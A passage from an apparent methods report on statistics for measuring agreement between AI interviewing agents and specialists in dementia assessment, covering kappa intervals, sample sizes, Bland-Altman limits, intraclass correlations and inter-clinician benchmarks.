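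Anyone with the original labels can avoid guessing ρ by bootstrapping whole patients. Each draw takes all of a patient's pairs, which preserves the correlation among them. Resampling the 229 pairs individually would again ignore that correlation. Bootstrapping patients works for kappa, sensitivity and the averaged kappa, and it would be the best method for Emory's pooled results. With only 24 patients, the intervals still tend to be slightly too narrow, because a small sample rarely includes the most unusual patients.

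### When a perfect result has no margin of error

Bootstrapping fails when there are no disagreements to resample. *When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models recover when a patient interrupts them during a follow-up call after cataract surgery. Two annotators read 60 simulated dialogues and labelled whether the model had asked about redness of the eye. They agreed on all 60, so kappa was 1.000, and the bootstrap interval from 1,000 resamples was 1.000 to 1.000.

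That interval has no width because resampling from 60 matches always produces 60 matches. It doesn't show that 60 dialogues are enough to remove all doubt about how well the annotators agree. When Ellis and colleagues compared an AI judge's labels with the annotators' on the same 60 dialogues, they found one mismatch, which gave a kappa of 0.942 with an interval of 0.795 to 1.000.

An exact interval for raw agreement does not have this defect. If the true agreement rate is *A*, the probability of 60 matches in a row is *A*⁶⁰. The lower limit is the value of *A* at which that probability is 2.5%:

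0.025^(1/60) = 0.940

The two annotators' results are therefore compatible with a true agreement of 94%. The kappa of 0.942 for the AI judge implies that about one label in six belonged to the rarer category. With that split, 94% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.79, which is a more realistic lower limit than 1.000.

Another perfect kappa in the same study is based on even less evidence. The annotators also rated whether 74 simulated interruptions were realistic, and both rejected the same two. If one annotator had accepted one of those two, raw agreement would have been 98.6%, but kappa would have fallen from 1 to 0.66. Ellis and colleagues did use a suitable method elsewhere, reporting a Wilson interval of 88.6% to 100% for the failure rate when all four models failed to deliver the required advice in 30 out of 30 interrupted calls.

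Breithaupt and colleagues also chose a Wilson interval for their specificity of 100%. A bootstrap interval would have been 100% to 100%. The exact lower limit for the reconstructed 88 out of 88 is 95.9%, close to the published 95.8%. Clustering is harder to allow for here, because a table without errors cannot show whether errors would occur together. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the exact lower limit would be 94.9%.

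Counting patients instead of symptoms avoids any assumption about ρ. If all 25 patients contributed at least one "absent" pair, none of the 25 had a false alarm, and the exact interval for the share of patients who would have one is 0% to 14%. This interval accounts only for chance, not for the consensus reading's bias towards the agent's positive findings.

The SIGDIAL slides by Breithaupt and colleagues report a specificity of 100% "across all conditions", with an interval of 95.8% to 100%. That interval fits only the two versions of the agent combined. For one version with half of the pairs, the lower limit would be about 92%.

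### How many patients a study needs

Researchers can plan for a chosen precision by working backwards from the standard error. Cantor (1996), in *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa*, tabulates a variance factor, called *V* here, for different kappas and different rates of positive findings. The number of patients for an interval of plus or minus *w* is:

*n* = *V* × (1.96 / *w*)²

If both interviewers label the same share *q* of patients "present", the factor is:

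*V* = (1 − kappa) × [(1 − kappa)(1 − 2 × kappa) + kappa(2 − kappa) / (2*q*(1 − *q*))]

For a kappa of 0.7 and a symptom that each interviewer finds in half the patients, *V* is 0.3 × (−0.12 + 1.82) = 0.51. An interval of plus or minus 0.10 requires 0.51 × 384 = 196 patients. Cantor's tables stop at 10%, so the 5% row below comes from the formula.

The last column, calculated with the goodness-of-fit method, shows how many patients are needed for the lower limit to reach 0.5 if the observed kappa is 0.7. All the numbers are for one symptom, with one pair per patient.

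| Share labelled "present" | *V* | Patients for ±0.20 | Patients for ±0.10 | Patients for a lower limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 49 | 196 | 73 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 79 | 314 | 109 |
| 5% | 2.84 | 273 | 1,091 | 345 |

The rarest symptom requires more than five times as many patients as the most balanced one, because the number of positive findings limits precision. Each interviewer would find the rarest symptom in about 55 of 1,091 patients and the most balanced one in 98 of 196.

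The last column lists between a quarter and a half more patients than the ±0.20 column, even though an interval of 0.7 plus or minus 0.20 also has a lower limit of 0.5. This is because the symmetric interval sets the lower limit too high. A study of the size in the last column would still have roughly an even chance of missing its target, because kappa might come out below 0.7. An 80% chance of a lower limit above 0.5 would take about twice as many patients as the last column lists.

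These calculations require a guess at kappa, which the study is often meant to estimate. Cantor suggests using the largest value of *V* when researchers are reluctant to guess. With a balanced 50% split, that value is 1, which raises the sample size needed for a precision of ±0.10 from 196 to 385. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005), a review for physical therapy researchers, also includes sample-size tables.

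Much greater precision is rarely practical. According to the NCSS manual, a confidence interval with a total width of 0.1 around a kappa of 0.6 requires 984 subjects when raw agreement is 80% and 4,672 when it is 95%.

The numbers in the table are for usable pairs, but a study loses many pairs before the analysis. At Emory, only about 26% of symptom pairs had a clear answer from both interviews. At that rate, 196 usable pairs for one symptom would take about 750 patients. Six of the 30 patients (20%) in the first version also lacked a usable specialist interview, and the same loss would raise the total to about 940. A closing checklist for specialists would take far less effort than recruiting hundreds more patients.

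Estimating a pooled kappa takes many fewer patients because each patient contributes several pairs. If ρ is 0.1 and patients provide as many usable pairs as at Emory, an interval of plus or minus 0.10 around a pooled kappa of 0.70 requires 196 × 1.85 = 363 pairs, or about 38 patients. A single clinic could recruit that many, but mixing common and rare symptoms would still inflate the pooled kappa.

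Comparing two versions of an agent takes more patients than evaluating one. *Interval Estimation for a Difference Between Intraclass Kappa Statistics* (Donner and Zou, 2002) develops confidence intervals for the difference between two independent kappas. The method assumes one pair of ratings per subject, and the intervals perform well with as few as 25 subjects per group. The first Emory comparison had 12 patients for each way of prompting the agent.

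### Recruiting patients with rare symptoms

Researchers can recruit people whose medical records already mention delusions instead of waiting for enough patients with delusions to arrive. This enrichment gives a much more precise estimate of sensitivity, but they have to reweight the results to get a kappa that applies to an ordinary clinic.

In an invented example, a study recruits 60 patients with recorded delusions and 60 without.

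| Patients | Both find delusions | Only the agent | Only the specialist | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions in the record | 45 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| No delusions in the record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 54 |

Kappa for all 120 patients is 0.73. In a clinic where 5% of patients have delusions in their records, the first row should count for 5% of the total and the second for 95%. Each patient in the second row then has 19 times the weight of a patient in the first, and kappa falls to 0.50.

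The reweighted kappa can also change substantially with one patient's result. Both interviews found delusions in only one patient who had no record of them. If neither had, the unweighted kappa would still be 0.73, but the reweighted kappa would drop from 0.50 to 0.41. Enrichment improves the estimate of how often the agent finds delusions that are present, but it does little to improve the estimate of kappa in the clinic, which depends heavily on rare positive findings among the many patients with no recorded delusions.

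Patients with delusions in their records may also be the easiest to identify, because someone has already asked about the symptom and got an answer. An agent could identify these patients well and still miss those who have never told a doctor. Specialists who have read the records will know what to ask, and those who know about the recruitment plan will expect to find delusions more often than usual. Researchers should at least select patients from records made before either interview, and not tell the specialists about the plan or which patients were selected under it. Selecting patients because the agent had found delusions would leave out the patients whose delusions it missed.

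Recruiting at several clinics provides more patients with rare symptoms without changing the mix of patients. Breithaupt and colleagues list a larger study at several sites among their next steps. But patients at the same clinic share specialists and local habits of questioning, so the data would be clustered by clinic as well as by patient.

Before combining results from different clinics, researchers would also want to know whether agreement differs between them. Banerjee and colleagues describe two tests. One uses each clinic's standard error and cannot be calculated if any clinic has a kappa of exactly 1, which happens fairly often in small samples. The other compares observed with predicted counts, as the goodness-of-fit interval does, and works better when clinics have fewer than about 100 patients each. Neither test works if a clinic has no patient in whom either interview found the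 symptom, which is likely for delusions at a clinic with only 20 or 30 patients.

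## Comparing symptom counts and severity scores

When a symptom is rare, most patients get the same label, "absent", and each patient adds little information. Symptom counts and severity scores vary much more between patients, so they provide more information in a small study. But they need different statistics from yes/no labels, and the AI and the specialist can give similar totals while disagreeing about individual symptoms.

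### Outcomes with more than two values

Breithaupt and colleagues recorded whether each symptom was present but not its severity. Clinicians often stage dementia with the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), an interview with the patient and an informant. The clinician rates six areas, including memory, orientation and personal care, as 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. A fixed rule that gives priority to memory converts these ratings into a global rating, from 0 for no dementia to 3 for severe dementia. The Sum of Boxes is the total of the six ratings. For behaviour, clinicians can use the Neuropsychiatric Inventory. They ask an informant about twelve symptoms, such as delusions and apathy, and multiply the frequency of each by its severity.

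| Outcome | Possible values | Suitable statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of one symptom | None, mild, moderate, severe | Weighted kappa |
| Global CDR | 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | Weighted kappa |
| CDR Sum of Boxes | 0 to 18 | Limits of agreement, with an intraclass correlation or Lin's coefficient |
| Neuropsychiatric Inventory total | 0 to 144 | The same |
| Number of symptoms | 0 to 35 on Emory's list | The same, if the counts are not crowded near zero |

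The choices in the table broadly follow *Reliability and measurement error*, a University of California, San Francisco textbook chapter that uses weighted kappa for ordered grades and Bland-Altman plots for continuous measurements.

### Weighted kappa for ordered grades

Ordinary kappa counts "mild" against "severe" as no worse than "mild" against "moderate". Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

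weighted kappa = 1 − average observed penalty / average penalty expected if the ratings were independent

With linear weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the number of grades between the two ratings. Quadratic weights square that number, so a three-grade disagreement receives nine times the penalty of a one-grade disagreement.

In an invented example, a specialist puts 25 of 100 patients in each of four grades. The agent agrees on 70 patients and rates the other 30 one grade higher, ten from each of the three lower grades. The average squared disagreement is 0.30, and it would be 2.50 if the two sets of ratings had the same totals but were independent. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.30 / 2.50 = 0.88. Kappa is 0.76 with linear weights and 0.60 without weights. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the data and name them in the paper.

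None of these three figures shows that the agent made all 30 errors in the same direction. A similar bias occurred with real patients in a study by Leng, He and colleagues (2025), *A GPT-4o-powered framework for identifying cognitive impairment stages in electronic health records*. The researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned the CDR from specialists' notes on 769 memory clinic patients, and GPT-4o then used the notes to estimate each patient's global CDR rating. Quadratic weighted kappa between its ratings and the clinicians' was 0.79, 0.80 or 0.83, depending on the prompting method, but with all three methods GPT-4o consistently rated patients as more impaired than the clinicians did. Even with a kappa as high as 0.83, a clinic that relied on these ratings would tend to overstate how far the disease had advanced.

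The CDR's five grades (0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3) are also unevenly spaced. If researchers renumber them from 1 to 5, confusing 0 with 0.5 counts as much as confusing 2 with 3. If they keep the original ratings and use quadratic weights, confusing 2 with 3 counts four times as much. Neither choice is wrong, but the difference between no dementia and very mild dementia can matter more to a patient than the difference between moderate and severe dementia.

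### Why correlation is not agreement

Suppose an agent finds exactly three more symptoms than the specialist in each of five patients:

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's count | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Agent's count | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

The correlation is 1, the highest possible value, because the five points lie on a straight line. But the two counts differ in every patient, and the agent's count is more than twice the specialist's in patient A.

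Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, made this argument with two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Readings from 17 people had a correlation of 0.94, although the meters differed by up to about 80 litres per minute. Correlation also depends on how much the readings vary between people. It fell to 0.88 among people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above. Bland and Altman point out that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well within each subgroup than in the whole group.

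The c-index, or concordance index, has the same limitation. It is the probability that the agent ranks two patients in the same order as the specialist, given that the specialist's counts for them differ. Random ranking gives 0.5, and the five patients above give 1. When the reference is a yes/no diagnosis, the c-index equals the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a test separates people with and without a disease.

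Lin's concordance correlation coefficient has a similar name but measures agreement. Lawrence Lin proposed it in 1989:

Lin's coefficient = 2 × covariance / (variance of agent's counts + variance of specialist's counts + squared difference between their means)

In the example, the covariance and both variances are 8 and the means differ by 3, so Lin's coefficient is 16 / (8 + 8 + 9) = 0.64. It reaches 1 only when every pair of counts is identical. Quadratic weighted kappa is Lin's coefficient applied to numbered grades, so the agent that overrated 30 of 100 patients scores 0.88 on both. A reported "concordance" of 0.9 could be either coefficient, so authors should give the full name.

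### Which intraclass correlation?

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between patients, as in the reliability calculation for the disability assessments above. Researchers use several forms of the ICC. In the formulas below, *P* is the variance between patients, *I* is the variance from consistent differences between interviewers, *E* is the remaining error variance, and *W* is the total variance within patients.

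| Form | Formula | Five patients above |
|---|---|---|
| One-way, ICC(1,1) | *P* / (*P* + *W*) | 0.63 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement, ICC(2,1) | *P* / (*P* + *I* + *E*) | 0.69 |
| Two-way, consistency, ICC(3,1) | *P* / (*P* + *E*) | 1.00 |

The one-way form suits studies in which different interviewers see different patients and nobody can separate the interviewers' effects. The consistency form excludes constant differences between interviewers, so the agent that always adds three symptoms gets a perfect score. The absolute-agreement form is the right choice for an AI interviewer whose count will replace a specialist's or be used alongside it. With two interviews per patient, this form is almost the same as Lin's coefficient, and the gap between 0.69 and 0.64 here comes from having only five patients.

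The second number in the name shows whether the ICC describes one rating or an average of several. Averaging *k* ratings raises the ICC to *k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC). In Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, four audiologists rated the quality of hearing consultations from transcripts, with two raters for each transcript. The ICC for the overall score was 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the average of two. A clinic that plans one agent interview per patient needs the ICC for a single rating.

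Correlations between pairs of raters in that study ranged from 0.57 to 0.92 for individual parts of the score. Some of these are much higher than the ICCs, probably in part because the raters used the scale differently. On a five-point scale, one rater scored the AI's consultations an average of 2.34 points above the human ones, and another only 0.64 points above. Differences in how strict raters are or how widely they spread their scores lower an ICC for absolute agreement but not a correlation.

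Like correlation, the ICC rises when patients' scores vary more. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT scored depression on the 21-item Hamilton scale from transcripts of interviews with ten simulated patients. The ICC between its total scores and those in the patients' scripts was 0.97, but the scripted totals varied widely, from 2 to 27, with a standard deviation of 9.4. ChatGPT's typical error, estimated from these figures, was about two points. If the scripted totals had a standard deviation of only 3, errors of the same size would give an ICC of about 0.79.

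Estimating an ICC precisely also requires many patients. According to *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, it takes 401 subjects, each measured twice, to estimate an ICC of 0.70 to within 0.05.

### Bland-Altman analysis, step by step

A doctor who reads that the ICC is 0.8 still does not know how many symptoms the agent's count might be off by. Bland and Altman's method answers in symptoms. Suppose an agent and a specialist each interview the same 24 patients:

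1. For each patient, subtract the specialist's count from the agent's.
2. Plot the difference against the average of the two counts. Plotting it against either count alone would create a misleading trend, because that count is part of the difference.
3. Calculate the mean difference, which estimates the bias. Here the agent finds 1.5 more symptoms than the specialist.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the differences, here 3.
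5. Calculate the limits of agreement, the range expected to hold about 95% of the differences: 1.5 ± 1.96 × 3, or −4.4 to 7.4.
6. Calculate the uncertainty of each limit. Its standard error is about √(3*s*²/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation and *n* the number of patients. Here that is √(27/24) = 1.06. Multiplying by 2.07, the value for 24 patients from the *t* distribution, gives a margin of 2.2.

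In a typical patient, the agent might find anywhere from four fewer symptoms than the specialist to seven more. The approximate confidence interval for the upper limit is 5.2 to 9.6. *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman's approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement* (Shieh, 2018) recommends an exact method because the uncertainty is lopsided in small samples. The exact interval is 5.7 to 10.2, so the approximate one understates how many more symptoms the agent might find. Estimating each limit to within one symptom would take about 104 patients.

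The mean difference of 1.5 symptoms per patient matches the January Emory totals of 208 and 171 symptoms in 25 patients. The standard deviation of 3 is invented, because calculating the real one requires both counts for each patient, which Breithaupt and colleagues did not publish. They could report these counts in a 25-row table.

A symptom count also depends on how many symptoms the interviewer asks about. In the first Emory table, the agent found about 0.7 fewer symptoms per patient than the specialists among those with a clear answer from both interviews, so its higher total in January seems to come from asking about more symptoms. Researchers should calculate the limits for the whole list and again for the symptoms that both interviewers raised.

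### Deciding how close is close enough

Whether the limits of agreement are narrow enough for an agent to be acceptable is "a clinical decision, not a statistical one", as Bland writes in *Interpreting the limits of agreement*. For blood pressure, a researcher might accept two methods whose readings are within 10 mm Hg of each other. For an AI interviewer, clinicians would have to decide how many symptoms the agent could miss or add before the patient's care might change.

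The acceptable limits should be set before the study, because once the results are in, it is easy to argue that seven extra symptoms are harmless since a doctor can check them. The limits need not be symmetric. A clinic might tolerate six extra symptoms but only two missed ones, because missed symptoms are harder to correct. The hypothetical agent would exceed both limits.

A significant difference in means does not rule out acceptable agreement. Bland and Altman describe two ways to measure oxygen in the blood that differed by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The limits of agreement were −2.0 to 2.8 percentage points, which they considered narrow enough to accept the newer method for clinical use.

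Stevens, Steiner and MacKay (2017) propose summarising agreement as the probability that two methods give results close enough for the methods to be interchangeable. If clinicians would accept a difference of up to three symptoms, that probability is about 70% for the invented agent. This is easier to explain than a pair of limits, and it includes the clinical threshold in the result.

König, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Automated remote speech-based testing of individuals with cognitive decline*, reported a similar probability from a Bayesian version of Bland-Altman analysis. A chatbot telephoned 78 people with normal cognition or varying degrees of impairment and tested how many words they could name from a category. The researchers compared word counts from automatic and manual transcriptions, and estimated a 93% probability that a new difference between the counts would be smaller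 than the minimally important difference. Agreement was only fair on subtler features, such as how people grouped related words.

A later study with Apple's speech recognition, *Accuracy of Speech-to-Text Transcription in a Digital Cognitive Assessment for Older Adults*, found that automated transcripts differed from human ones, but not enough to have practical effects on how the assessment characterised people's cognition. Both studies are reassuring about transcription, which is one part of a voice-based interviewer, though a word list is much simpler than a conversation about symptoms.

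### When counts do not fit the method

Symptom counts cannot go below zero. If the specialist finds one symptom, the agent can find at most one fewer, but the limits above allow for 4.4 fewer. The minimum of zero also makes patients with few symptoms cluster in a corner of the plot. The Sum of Boxes has the same problems at both ends of its scale.

Counts are also whole numbers, so several patients can fall on the same point, and a plot of 24 patients may show only 15 dots. Using larger dots for shared points solves this. A more serious problem arises if the counts match exactly in most patients but differ greatly in a few. *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis* notes that the usual limits assume the differences are normally distributed. These limits therefore describe such data badly. With so few patients, the best remedy is to publish every pair of counts.

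Differences often grow with severity, because two interviewers have more to disagree about when a patient has twelve symptoms than when a patient has three. Suppose the standard deviation of the differences is 1.5 in mild cases and 4.5 in severe ones. The limits of agreement should then extend 2.9 symptoms either side of the mean difference for mild cases and 8.8 for severe ones. Using a single standard deviation of 3 would put the limits 5.9 symptoms either side for all patients, which is too wide for mild cases and too narrow for severe ones.

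Bland and Altman's 1986 remedy was to analyse the logarithms of the measurements, which turns the limits into ratios. In their example, one measurement of how fast the heart muscle shortens could be anywhere from 20% below to 27% above another. Some patients will have no symptoms on one of the two lists, and their counts can't be analysed this way because zero has no logarithm. The regression method Bland and Altman described in 1999 can handle zeros and lets the limits widen as the average rises, but 24 patients provide little information about how quickly the limits should widen.

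### Equal totals from different symptoms

Two interviewers can count the same number of symptoms without agreeing on any of them. For example, a specialist might find that a patient repeats questions, gets lost, forgets appointments and misplaces things, which suggests Alzheimer's disease. The agent might find hallucinations, falls, disturbed sleep and tremor in the same patient, which points towards dementia with Lewy bodies. Both counts are four, so the difference is zero. If the interviewers found equal numbers of entirely different symptoms in every patient, the limits of agreement would be 0 to 0 and Lin's coefficient could be 1.

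Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in real data too. In the first Emory table, nine symptoms were found only by the agent. If each came from a different patient in whom the agent also missed a symptom, 18 of the 34 mismatches would cancel out in the symptom counts.

Chang and colleagues found that ChatGPT did well on the total score but poorly on some items. It failed on weight loss, giving all ten simulated patients a score of 0 although the correct scores varied, and the ICC was about zero. The ICC for insight was also about zero, but that is little evidence about ChatGPT's ability. Nearly all the correct scores were 0, which left almost no variation to detect, so the human experts did no better. The experts had a perfect ICC on 11 of the 21 items, compared with two for ChatGPT. Chang and colleagues warn that adding up items tends to inflate reliability.

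Researchers should use two-by-two tables to compare present/absent labels for single symptoms, because Bland-Altman analysis would not help. In the first Emory table, coding "present" as 1 and "absent" as 0 gives a mean difference of −0.07 and limits of agreement of −0.81 to 0.67. The differences can only be −1, 0 or 1, so only exact matches fall within these limits, and they make up 85% of the pairs rather than the intended 95%.

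### Scoring an interview and conducting one

An AI system can score well on any of these statistics without interviewing anyone. GPT-4o rated dementia from notes written by specialists, and ChatGPT scored depression from interviews conducted by human experts. These studies test whether a model can interpret information that someone else gathered.

*DiAbot* (Alshamlan, 2026) reports 99.86% accuracy, but only for the decision tree that calculates the global rating, not for the language model that conducts the CDR-style interview and rates the six areas. The tree was tested on ratings that clinicians had made in a large Alzheimer's study. Since a fixed rule produces the global rating from the six area ratings, the figure mainly shows that the tree learned the rule, as Alshamlan acknowledges.

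To check the interviewing, Alshamlan wrote 80 scripted patients and reviewed DiAbot's conversations with them. DiAbot covered all six areas every time, and its ratings exactly matched Alshamlan's in 76 cases (95%). Alshamlan was the only rater and was not blinded. Because both sets of ratings were based on the same conversations, comparing them tested only the scoring. If each script had specified the correct ratings in advance, comparing DiAbot's ratings with those would have shown whether its questions drew out what the patient had to tell.

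| Study | Who questioned the patients | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| König and colleagues | A telephone chatbot | Two transcriptions of the same call |
| Leng and colleagues | Memory clinic specialists | GPT-4o's and clinicians' CDR ratings |
| Chang and colleagues | Human experts, with simulated patients | ChatGPT's scores and the scripts' scores |
| Li and colleagues | An AI and human audiologists separately, with simulated patients | Raters' quality scores for the consultations |
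| Alshamlan | DiAbot, with scripted patients | Two sets of ratings from the same conversation |

Only Li and colleagues had an AI and human specialists (audiologists) interview the same patients separately, and those patients were simulated by another language model. The AI's consultations averaged 4.30 out of 5 for quality, and the audiologists' averaged 2.96. This comparison tests interviewing, but the AI had learned from feedback based on the 21-item scoring guide that the raters used, and the audiologists never saw that guide. The ICCs measure agreement between raters, not between the AI and the audiologists, and the study did not compare the symptoms that the AI and the audiologists elicited.

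In a comparable test of DiAbot, the system and a blinded clinician would each interview the same real patients, with an informant, and rate the CDR independently. Weighted kappa would suit the global rating, and limits of agreement would suit the Sum of Boxes, with the six areas reported separately. Alshamlan has not yet measured the accuracy of the whole system from first question to final rating, but plans a blinded study with real patients and informants.

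## Using agreement between specialists as the yardstick

An AI interviewer's kappa with specialists is hard to judge without knowing how well two specialists agree after interviewing the same patients separately. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reported a pooled kappa of only 0.28 for major depressive disorder between two clinicians who separately interviewed the same adults. An AI interviewer with that kappa would look useless, even though it might have agreed with each clinician as well as they agreed with each other.

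### Shared recordings and separate interviews

Many published figures for agreement between clinicians come from two people rating the same interview, live or on video. Both hear the same questions and answers, so they can disagree only about what the answers mean. When two specialists, or an AI interviewer and a specialist, conduct separate interviews, they can also get different answers.

In an invented example, patients who have had falls mention them in 80% of interviews, independently each time, and raters never misunderstand an answer. Two people who watch the same recording will always agree about these patients, but two who interview them separately will agree on only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). An agent exactly as good as the specialists would also agree with each of them on 68% of these patients, which would look poor compared with 100% agreement from recordings.

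Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues (2010), in *Moving Toward DSM-5*, criticised earlier reliability studies in which everyone rated the same interview, because the results leave out differences between interviewers and "day-to-day inconsistency of response by the patient". In the DSM-III trials, two clinicians rated the same interview for a third of the patients. In the DSM-IV trials, pairs of clinicians often rated the same videotape. The DSM-5 trials used only separate interviews, and the researchers expected lower agreement than in the DSM-IV trials, which had carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians.

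### How well clinicians agree about dementia

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes trials that enrolled 2,246 patients at 11 sites. More than 86% of the patients had two diagnostic interviews, four hours to two weeks apart. The researchers thought this interval was long enough for the two diagnoses to be independent and short enough that few patients would fall ill or recover in between. Clinicians interviewed in their usual way, without knowing any previous diagnosis, and then completed a computerised checklist of symptoms.

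Two sites provided usable results for the manual's two categories of cognitive decline. Major neurocognitive disorder roughly corresponds to dementia, and mild neurocognitive disorder is a smaller decline that leaves the person independent.

| Diagnosis | Mayo Clinic | UCLA | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.90) | 0.80 (0.65 to 0.90) | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.88) |
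| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.76 (0.60 to 0.88) | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.32) | 0.48 (0.38 to 0.58) |

The pooled kappa of 0.48 for mild disorder does not reflect agreement at either clinic. Agreement may have differed between the clinics because UCLA's patients were 74 years old on average and the Mayo Clinic's were 48. Mild decline is hard to tell from normal ageing, and a younger group probably contains more people who clearly have no cognitive disorder. Whatever the cause, a researcher who used the Mayo Clinic's figure as the standard for an AI interviewer at UCLA would have set a target that UCLA's own clinicians could not meet. The specialists' figure therefore needs to come from the same patients as the AI interviewer's.

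*The reliability and validity of DSM 5 diagnostic criteria for neurocognitive disorder*, a study of people with Down syndrome, found a similar gap, with kappas of 0.73 for major disorder and 0.49 for mild disorder.

These kappas are not a yardstick for the Emory agent's reconstructed 0.70, because they measure agreement on one diagnosis at a time, whereas the Emory figure pools many symptoms. The trials also took place under different conditions. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, notes that the clinicians had to reach a diagnosis from a single interview with minimal information from other people. Informants might help two dementia specialists agree, but could make them disagree by telling them different things.

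The trials called a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79 "very good" and one of 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results were out, objected to plans to accept low kappas, noting that researchers in another field of medicine had called values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". The objection is fair when the question is whether a diagnosis is good enough to guide treatment. It matters less when the question is whether an agent does as well as a specialist, because the answer depends on the specialists' kappa, whatever label that value is given.

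### Ratings of dementia severity and symptoms

Most of the evidence on agreement in the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), which clinicians use to stage dementia, comes from raters scoring the same recordings. *Reliability of the Washington University Clinical Dementia Rating* (1988) used videotapes, and an archived review, *Clinical Dementia Rating Scale (CDR)* (2006), gives that study's weighted kappa as 0.87 among five clinicians. In *Interrater reliability of the clinical dementia rating in a multicenter trial* (2000), Rockwood, Strang and colleagues had 24 physicians and nurses score four videotaped interviews. Overall kappa was 0.62, and kappas for the individual areas the scale covers ranged from 0.33 to 0.88. They reported important difficulties in reliably rating early dementia, the stage at which a pre-visit interview would be most useful.

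The review also lists a kappa of 0.83 for a study of 82 investigators. But the abstract of that study, *Clinical dementia rating training and reliability in multicenter* (1997), reports 83% agreement with "gold standard" scores. The review seems to have reported this percentage as a kappa. It is therefore safer to take a human benchmark from the original paper.

The original 1982 CDR study did use separate interviews. A second interviewer, blinded to the first result, saw 90 people six to nine months later. The review gives the results in enough detail to reconstruct a table.

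| First rating | Second: 0 | Second: 0.5 | Second: 1 | Second: 2 | Second: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (no dementia)** | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.5 (questionable)** | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **1 (mild)** | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6 | 1 |

The ratings matched in 78 people (87%), and linearly weighted kappa was 0.86, almost the same as on videotape. But 50 of those matches were people rated 0 (no dementia) both times. Among the other 40 people, raw agreement was 70% and weighted kappa was 0.50. These figures probably understate how well the interviewers agreed, because 11 of the 12 changes were towards more severe dementia, and some of these people will have got worse between interviews. A memory clinic study would have few patients rated 0 twice, so its agreement should be closer to the lower figures. All the percentages and kappas from this table are reconstructions.

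In other studies, clinicians based their ratings on even more of the same information. In *Neurological Disorders in Central Spain, Second Survey*, 27 neurologists read the same 30 medical histories. Kappa was 0.76 for whether each person had dementia, mild impairment or normal cognition, but only 0.34 for mild dementia. In *Reliability and validity of the international dementia alliance schedule for the assessment*, an interviewer and a silent observer scored the same conversation about a patient's condition and care. The intraclass correlation for the total score was 0.93.

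Evidence on single symptoms is less complete. *Decreasing Incidence and Prevalence of Dementia Among Octogenarians* reports kappas of 0.74 to 1.00 for the signs and symptoms its researchers used to diagnose dementia. These came from "dual ratings", which usually means that two people rated the same examination, so agreement between separate interviews might be lower.

Fluctuations, meaning marked changes in alertness and attention, are a core feature of dementia with Lewy bodies and are particularly hard to judge. McKeith and colleagues found kappas of 0.50 to 0.88 when raters applied an early set of criteria for the disease, and the differences seemed to depend largely on the raters' experience. *Diagnosis and management of dementia with Lewy bodies* (2005), a consensus report, gives difficulty in recognising fluctuations as one reason the criteria missed cases. An agent might therefore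 disagree with specialists more about fluctuations than about falls, even if it is no worse than a second specialist at judging either. None of these studies measured how often two specialists who interview a patient separately find the same hallucinations.

### An earlier scripted interviewer

Psychiatric researchers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. The Epidemiologic Catchment Area study, a survey of mental disorders in five US communities, used lay interviewers who read out a fixed set of questions called the Diagnostic Interview Schedule. Psychiatrists later re-examined some of the participants in Baltimore and St Louis. In Baltimore, the psychiatrists' diagnoses agreed poorly with those from the lay interviews for most disorders. The poor agreement could mean that the scripted interview was inaccurate, that psychiatrists' diagnoses vary, or both.

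Lee Robins and colleagues, who developed the schedule, had also compared lay interviewers with psychiatrists when both used the same questions. That design separates the effect of the interviewer from that of the questions, and a study of an AI interviewer could copy it by having a trained person read the agent's questions to some patients. If the person and the agent both missed delusions that specialists found, the questions would need rewriting. If only the agent missed them, the fault would more likely lie in how it processed answers or followed up on them.

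### Measuring the extra disagreement

An agent is interchangeable with a specialist if replacing one specialist with the agent adds no more disagreement than replacing that specialist with another. Nancy Obuchowski developed a test of this idea for medical imaging, to find out whether a new kind of image could replace an old one. Applied to interviews, it needs one subtraction:

extra disagreement = agent-specialist disagreement − specialist-specialist disagreement

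Suppose two specialists and the agent each interview the same patients. Their three labels for a yes/no symptom can fall into only three patterns, shown here for 1,000 invented sets of labels.

| Pattern | Number | Agent-specialist disagreement | Specialist-specialist disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labels match | 745 | None | None |
| The specialists differ, so the agent matches one of them | 150 | Half of comparisons | All comparisons |
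| The specialists match and the agent differs | 105 | All comparisons | None |

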